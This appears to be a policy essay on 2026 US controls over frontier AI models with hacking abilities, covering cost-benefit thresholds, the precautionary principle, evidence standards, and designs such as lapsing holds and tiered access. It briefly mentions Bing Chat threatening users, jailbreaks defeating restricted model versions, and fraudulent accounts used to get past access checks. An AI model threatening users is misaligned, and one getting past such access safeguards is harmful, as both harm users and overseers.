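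Defenders lose access to the model as well. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* highlights the 2026 safety report's point that it is hard to restrict harmful uses of AI without slowing defensive innovation. Bengio and colleagues are also uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. If the control stops $40 billion of damage but leaves software flaws unrepaired that add $10 billion, the net share prevented is 0.3 and the break-even is 20%. If defenders lose more than attackers do, the control makes things worse at any value of p. Exemptions for trusted defenders reduce this loss, which is a good reason to have them in place on the first day rather than after two weeks, as happened in June.

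Rivals may respond to export controls by building their own models. That would make later controls less effective, and the rivals might end up with models that no American provider can monitor. It is hard to say how much a single control adds to their efforts, because Chinese developers were already working on competing models.

The formula also treats every attack prevented during the control as prevented for good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner's distinction between risk that builds up with time and risk that comes with each step of progress. If the danger comes mainly from the model's release, a six-month control may only postpone it. If half the attackers wait until the control ends, the share of the loss prevented falls to 0.2 and the break-even rises to 30%, unless defenders use the six months to repair their systems. Open models that catch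 up within months limit the benefit in the same way.

At least one omission favors acting early. L is an average, which may hide a small chance of a much larger loss. For example, a 90% chance of losing $10 billion and a 10% chance of losing $910 billion also average out to $100 billion. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that because failures can spread rapidly between connected systems, cost-benefit analysis can support precaution in some cases. Someone who cares only about the average loss would still act at a probability of 15%, but someone who especially wants to avoid the $910 billion loss might reasonably act at a lower one.

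### Sunstein's objection to precaution

The precautionary principle, the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete, has weaker and stronger versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Applied to AI, the Rio version would allow officials to restrict a model without proof of a hostile programme, provided the restriction was cost-effective. The Wingspread version would have required Anthropic to show that Fable 5 could not help a foreign intelligence service, which no developer could show about a capable model.

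Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because it leads "in no direction at all". Both action and inaction create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. If the government restricts the flaw-finding model, companies may miss holes in their software that criminals later use. If it doesn't, spies may use the model to find the same holes. He thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook others. For example, they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they often think about how bad an outcome would be without asking how likely it is.

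Sunstein accepts that a low risk may be enough to justify regulation, and that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism. But he opposes a fixed low threshold. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he says a rule against any course of action with a 1% chance of causing significant harm would forbid almost everything people could do, and perhaps everything.

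*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) proposes a narrower version of the precautionary principle, in which it makes sense to guard against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. It gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which the paper calls uncertainty rather than risk.

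The first reason fits easily into the break-even calculation. City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios, by Cass R. Sunstein*, a review of his later book, quotes his example that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 50% chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths. With the values used above, a 1% chance of an attack would justify the six-month control only if the loss were at least $1.5 trillion, three times Anterola and colleagues' central estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime. An official who thinks an attack on power grids or banks might be that bad would have to argue for that estimate.

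The second reason seems weaker for export controls than for a slow problem such as climate change. The burden of restricting an AI model also comes at once, but it falls largely on one company and on foreigners who can't vote. An official who fails to prevent an attack is likely to be blamed, whereas hardly anyone will notice an attack that a better-equipped defender would have stopped. These incentives could lead officials to act too readily as well as too late.

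Sunstein's own objection applies to the third reason if people consider the worst case on only one side. Restricting a model also has a worst case, such as a hospital network that fails because its defenders lost access to the model that would have found the flaw. His principle is useful when one worst case is clearly much worse or harder to reverse than the other. That may be true of publishing the weights of a very dangerous model, but it is much less obvious for a hosted model that thousands of defenders already use.

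### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, many of them computer scientists, called in 2024 for AI policy based on scientific understanding. They argued that if policymakers choose "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Others made similar arguments against particular laws. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill that year, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science.

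Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no record of a new kind of accident until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight, so they should have reassured engineers much less than they did.

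They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent decades calling for more research as a way to delay regulation. Five of the 17 researchers had industry affiliations that the 2024 article did not disclose, including a senior post at Meta. The nondisclosure is a fair criticism of the article, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco and fossil fuel cases are also disputes that industry eventually lost. Cases in which regulators waited and the danger proved imaginary get less attention, so the comparison can't show how often a demand for evidence is a delaying tactic.

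Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models or report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, although not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules produce the missing evidence with only a modest burden. They list 15 such measures, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government institute for AI.

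This gives less support to early export controls than their criticism of evidence-based policy might suggest. A ban on foreign access is a substantive rule, and they accept that weak evidence may justify delaying rules of that kind. China's temporary requirement to register exports of listed technologies is closer to a process rule, because it gathers information before officials decide what to restrict. However, a registration procedure can be slow enough to work like a ban.

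In July 2025, Bommasani and a slightly larger group took a position closer to their critics'. They acknowledged that industries had used inconclusive evidence to prevent action, and this time they listed their commercial ties. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require large developers to disclose more about safety, and protect independent researchers who look for faults. They also supported rules that state in advance which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about when evidence will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. The two groups still differ on compute thresholds. Bommasani's group warns against relying on them absolutely, while Casper and colleagues think a threshold is good enough for deciding who has to register, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork.

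Neither group says how much evidence should be enough when a substantive control can work only before the evidence arrives. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* partly answers this. It criticises regulators for postponing decisions until an "evidentiary burden" has been met, and suggests they may need to change safety standards after interim tests reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for final results or a precise probability. If early tests of the flaw-finding model looked alarming and its developer was about to publish the weights, the official could delay publication until testing finished. At $1 billion a month, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion.

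## What the cases share and how evidence can be matched to a control

Officials deciding whether to restrict a technology have seldom had good figures for a break-even calculation. The table shows what evidence they had in seven decisions and what followed. The last row covers the controls that supplier countries adopted between 1990 and 1992 on goods for weapons programmes, after years of selling such goods to Iraq.

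| Decision | Evidence about a named adversary | Evidence of capability | Alternatives elsewhere | Breadth | Could officials reverse it? | Did they publish reasons? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | Countries, but no public evidence of a plan | Strong for Mythos 5, modest for the Fable 5 bypass | Disputed | Two models, every foreign national | Yes, but not the loss of trust | No; reporters saw the letter | Commerce lifted it after 18 days and kept the power to reimpose it |
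| US control on model weights, 2025 | General threat assessments | A forecast | BIS exempted published weights | Private models above 10²⁶ operations, most countries | Yes | Yes for imposing it, no for dropping it | BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026 |
| Decision not to restrict open weights, 2024 | None | Little beyond existing tools | Foreign developers could publish similar models | No restriction | Only for future models | Yes, in detail | By July 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese |
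| Looser computer thresholds, 1996 | Countries in tiers, without a study of their needs | Good for American uses, poor for foreign ones | Few foreign makers, but resale was possible | Most countries | The rule, but not sales already made | Partly | Licences fell by about 90%; GAO later called the system ineffective |
| Encryption controls, 1990s | Mostly secret | Strong in general terms | Many specialised products, few convenient ones | Nearly all strong encryption | The rule, but not exports already made | In general terms | The government lifted most of them by 2000 |
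| Fission secrecy, 1939–40 | Germany, which had no programme at first | One laboratory finding | Other laboratories could repeat it | A few dozen physicists | Yes, until someone published | Only among physicists | It failed in 1939 and held from June 1940; Germany built no bomb |
| Controls on goods for weapons, 1990–92 | Iraq, which had used chemical weapons | Strong | Several supplier countries, which acted together | More than 60 listed items, plus any goods meant for weapons work | Yes | In general terms | Governments still use them |

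Seven well-known decisions are not a random sample, and some of the entries are matters of judgement. Still, evidence about adversaries does not seem to explain why controls ended. Officials loosened or dropped the controls on computers, encryption and model weights after companies with large civilian markets objected. They did not announce in any of these cases that they had learned something reassuring about an adversary. New evidence mattered most clearly in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group drew up its list of dual-use goods after inspectors found Iraq's enrichment programme.

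Evidence about alternatives should be the easiest to collect, because people can buy and test the products. Yet officials left much of this work to companies with a commercial interest in the findings. An American security company counted foreign encryption products, and Anthropic ran the only published comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals.

### What officials can take back

A provider can switch off a hosted model, so evidence about an adversary can still be useful if it arrives late. Evidence for a control on weights has to arrive before the weights are published, and the intelligence record on Iraq and the Soviet Union gives little reason to expect that it will. Requiring a named adversary before imposing a control will therefore often rule out controls on weights, while only delaying controls on hosted models.

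Restoring access does not undo all the harm, however. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access to Anthropic's models, so they had to bear their own losses.

### One company or a whole industry

The June order covered a narrow set of products but shut out a very broad group of people. Commerce issued it about a day after Amazon's warning, whereas NTIA took nine months just to give advice on open weights. When a danger appears suddenly, an order to one company may be the only control that can take effect in time.

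Such an order also needs evidence that justifies restricting this model and not its competitors. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, observes that the government never publicly identified a threshold that made Fable 5 riskier than comparable models. RUSI, a British defence research institute, writes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that without a common standard, companies also have to negotiate with officials one at a time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises the possibility of a president holding back one company's model while approving a rival's in which he had invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

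General rules are public and apply equally to competitors, but they can surprise companies too. The November 2026 rule on advanced chips set new conditions for chip designers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in Israel, among other places, could not qualify and faced immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

### Missing evidence and secret evidence

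A pause can help officials when evidence is missing, because a laboratory can use the time to test a model. If an agency already has the evidence in a secret report, a pause helps only if somebody with clearance reads the report and judges whether it supports the control. Officials who announce a temporary measure could say whether they are waiting for evidence or already have it, without revealing sources.

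Secret rules are harder to defend than secret evidence. Officials may have to hide how they know that a foreign service wants a model, but they can announce which abilities will lead to a review. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that for decades the government published encryption key lengths and computer performance limits while keeping its assessment methods classified.

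### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump told a group of agencies to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave them 60 days to develop classified tests and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. Developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

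A draft of the order had allowed 90 days for review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on UK AISI's cyber tests, so a 90-day review could have used up 43% to 75% of a closed-model developer's lead. A 30-day review uses up 14% to 25%.

The trigger is a demonstrated capability. Nobody has to name an adversary, trace a route to harm or show that foreign models lack that capability. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model's ability to help people make biological weapons would not meet it.

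The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to its text. Just Security explains that the administration would have needed an existing or new statute to impose it. But Commerce claimed that export-control law gave it another way to block access, and Lutnick used it on 12 June.

### What the framework had become by December 2026

The White House met its 1 August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) show that the framework was still secret in September and October, and the White House does not appear to have published it since. A coalition from the left and right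 has asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that some companies have had a preview, which largely excluded open-source developers.

The best evidence of how the process works in practice comes from OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the framework was finished. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary system of preapproval. That seems a fair description of OpenAI's position two weeks after the order against Anthropic, but one launch does not show what would happen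 to a developer that refused.

The administration has since added a separate voluntary agreement, a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a turn towards lighter regulation. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These controls are partly meant to stop models from breaking into systems on their own. The reported terms do not specify which foreign users may have access to a model.

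The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October, has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI. It is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such reports would supply some of the evidence that officials lacked in June.

Meanwhile, the government's capacity for public testing has weakened. CAISI, since renamed, has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently become involved in the center's work and that staff were reporting informally to a White House office. An outsider in December 2026 therefore cannot tell how many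 models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took or what officials decided.

### Short controls that lapse

An interim control would begin when a test or a credible report suggests a model is dangerous. Commerce could then hold the model back for, say, 30 days. The hold would end automatically unless Commerce gave written reasons for extending it. De Mooy proposes similar limits for government reviews, with a fixed maximum period, release by default, and a right of appeal to another government authority. To continue a restriction after that, officials would have to identify their legal authority and explain their grounds.

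Officials could learn something useful in thirty days. In the earlier example, telling a 10% success rate from a 15% one took about 700 attempts with each model. UK AISI reported a cost of $85 for a full attempt with older closed models, so 700 attempts would cost roughly $60,000 per model. Officials would also need suitable targets and enough testers, but the attempts would cost far less than a long restriction.

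The design fails if renewal becomes routine. A 30-day control lasts an average of 150 days if officials renew it four times out of five regardless of the evidence, and 60 days if they renew it half the time. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, combined with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those checks would make careless renewal harder, though a court might take longer than 30 days to hear a case.

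### Commitments triggered by a capability

A developer can also commit in advance to add safeguards or limit access once a model reaches a stated score. The developer usually decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, but under the June executive order the NSA's director decides. The restriction should end when the safeguards hold up in tests or when freely available models reach the same score.

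In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its own framework. It kept the strongest cyber functions for selected testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. This required no knowledge of a foreign service's plans, and ordinary customers could still use the model for other work. If both versions run on the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, a serious jailbreak of the public one could defeat the restriction. The restriction also depends on a threshold that OpenAI set and can change.

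Self-assessment remains a problem when the government makes the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres depend on government contracts rather than money from the developers whose models they would test, so they would be better protected against pressure from companies than from the agencies.

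A threshold can also miss changes made after the test. De Mooy points out that low-cost training can add abilities without pushing a model over a compute limit, and recommends checking for material changes. If the threshold is secret, developers also cannot predict whether a model they are still training will need a review.

### Access in tiers

Under tiered access, a user's identity and purpose determine which of a model's functions they can use. A hospital's security team might get the full tool for finding security flaws, while the public gets a restricted version. The developer decides who qualifies, sometimes with the government, and can widen access as defenders repair their systems or open models catch up.

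RUSI traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared versions with chosen partners. The hard part is choosing the partners. About 100 organisations had approved access by August 2026, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no criteria for selecting them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A small bank or a foreign hospital could then show that it qualifies without contacts in Washington.

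RUSI also fears that developers will seek early-access arrangements with the government because they bring contracts, and will then find it harder to refuse other requests. It contrasts the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when the EU's AI Office may demand information and evaluate a model. A public legal basis lets a company check whether an official has exceeded their powers, though it doesn't guarantee good decisions.

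Tiers also depend on identity checks. The Chinese companies that copied Claude got past these checks with fraudulent accounts. Careful vetting may be practical for the few hundred organisations that need the strongest functions, but it would be much harder for millions of ordinary users.

### Whether broader and longer controls need more evidence

One proposal for choosing among these designs is to require more evidence for broader or longer-lasting controls. It might work as follows.

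| Control | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 30-day hold on one unreleased model | An alarming test result |
| Six-month restriction on one company's model | A comparison showing that freely available models cannot do the same |
| General rule with no end date | A traced route to harm, a reason why a narrower rule would fail, and an estimate of benefits and costs |

The proposal gives sensible answers for several of the older and newer cases. Szilard wanted a few dozen physicists to delay publication, so one laboratory finding and Fermi's guess of 10% would have been enough. The 2025 control on weights would have failed the proposal's test, because BIS applied it to most countries indefinitely based on a forecast. The evidence in June 2026 could have supported a short pause on Fable 5 but not the order that Lutnick signed. That order turned out to last 18 days, but officials should judge such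 an order by the period it authorises, and nobody has reported an end date in Lutnick's letter.

It makes sense to ask for more evidence the longer a control lasts, because officials have had more time to collect it and the control's benefit shrinks as open models catch up. Duration alone doesn't make a control less worthwhile, since one that lasts twice as long imposes twice the burden but may also stop twice as many attacks.

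Breadth is harder to judge, because some narrow controls do not work. Szilard's plan collapsed when one group in Paris refused to join, and Chinese companies evaded chip restrictions through foreign subsidiaries. Officials who want a broader rule should therefore have evidence that a narrower one would fail, which is different from more evidence of danger. The rule's effect on the people it covers also matters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list covers many ordinary goods, but a harmless buyer can still get a licence, whereas the June order ended access for a hospital in France.

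### Why temporary controls may persist

The strongest objection to interim controls is that they tend to outlast the reasons for them and that companies cannot plan around them. American physicists expected their secrecy about fission to be temporary, but much of it survived the war. BIS announced that it would not enforce the control on weights, then took 18 months to remove it. The June order and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 are evidence against the objection because each lasted less than three weeks, but two short restrictions in one month can establish a lasting habit of asking for permission.

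That habit may harm companies even when no control is in force. Recorded Future describes a business that builds a model into its work and later finds that some employees can no longer use it. It advises companies to keep alternatives ready and treat frontier AI as a "volatile asset". Axios' *AI+ Government* likewise attributes major uncertainty to the administration's case-by-case interventions. With an expiry date, customers know when an interruption will end, but they still don't know when the next one will begin.

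Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is often worse, because officials already claim the power to issue open-ended orders, as Lutnick did. A fixed maximum would reduce the uncertainty, and with published triggers and a 30-day limit, a developer could plan for a possible delay. A hold before release also does much less harm than a withdrawal afterwards. No hospital yet relied on GPT-5.6 for its defences when OpenAI limited its launch, whereas customers were already using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn.

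The reply holds only if officials keep to the time limit. Commerce could let one order lapse and issue another the next day, and under current law a court probably could not review whether the evidence justified it. To prevent this, Congress would have to require new evidence for each renewal and let judges check it.
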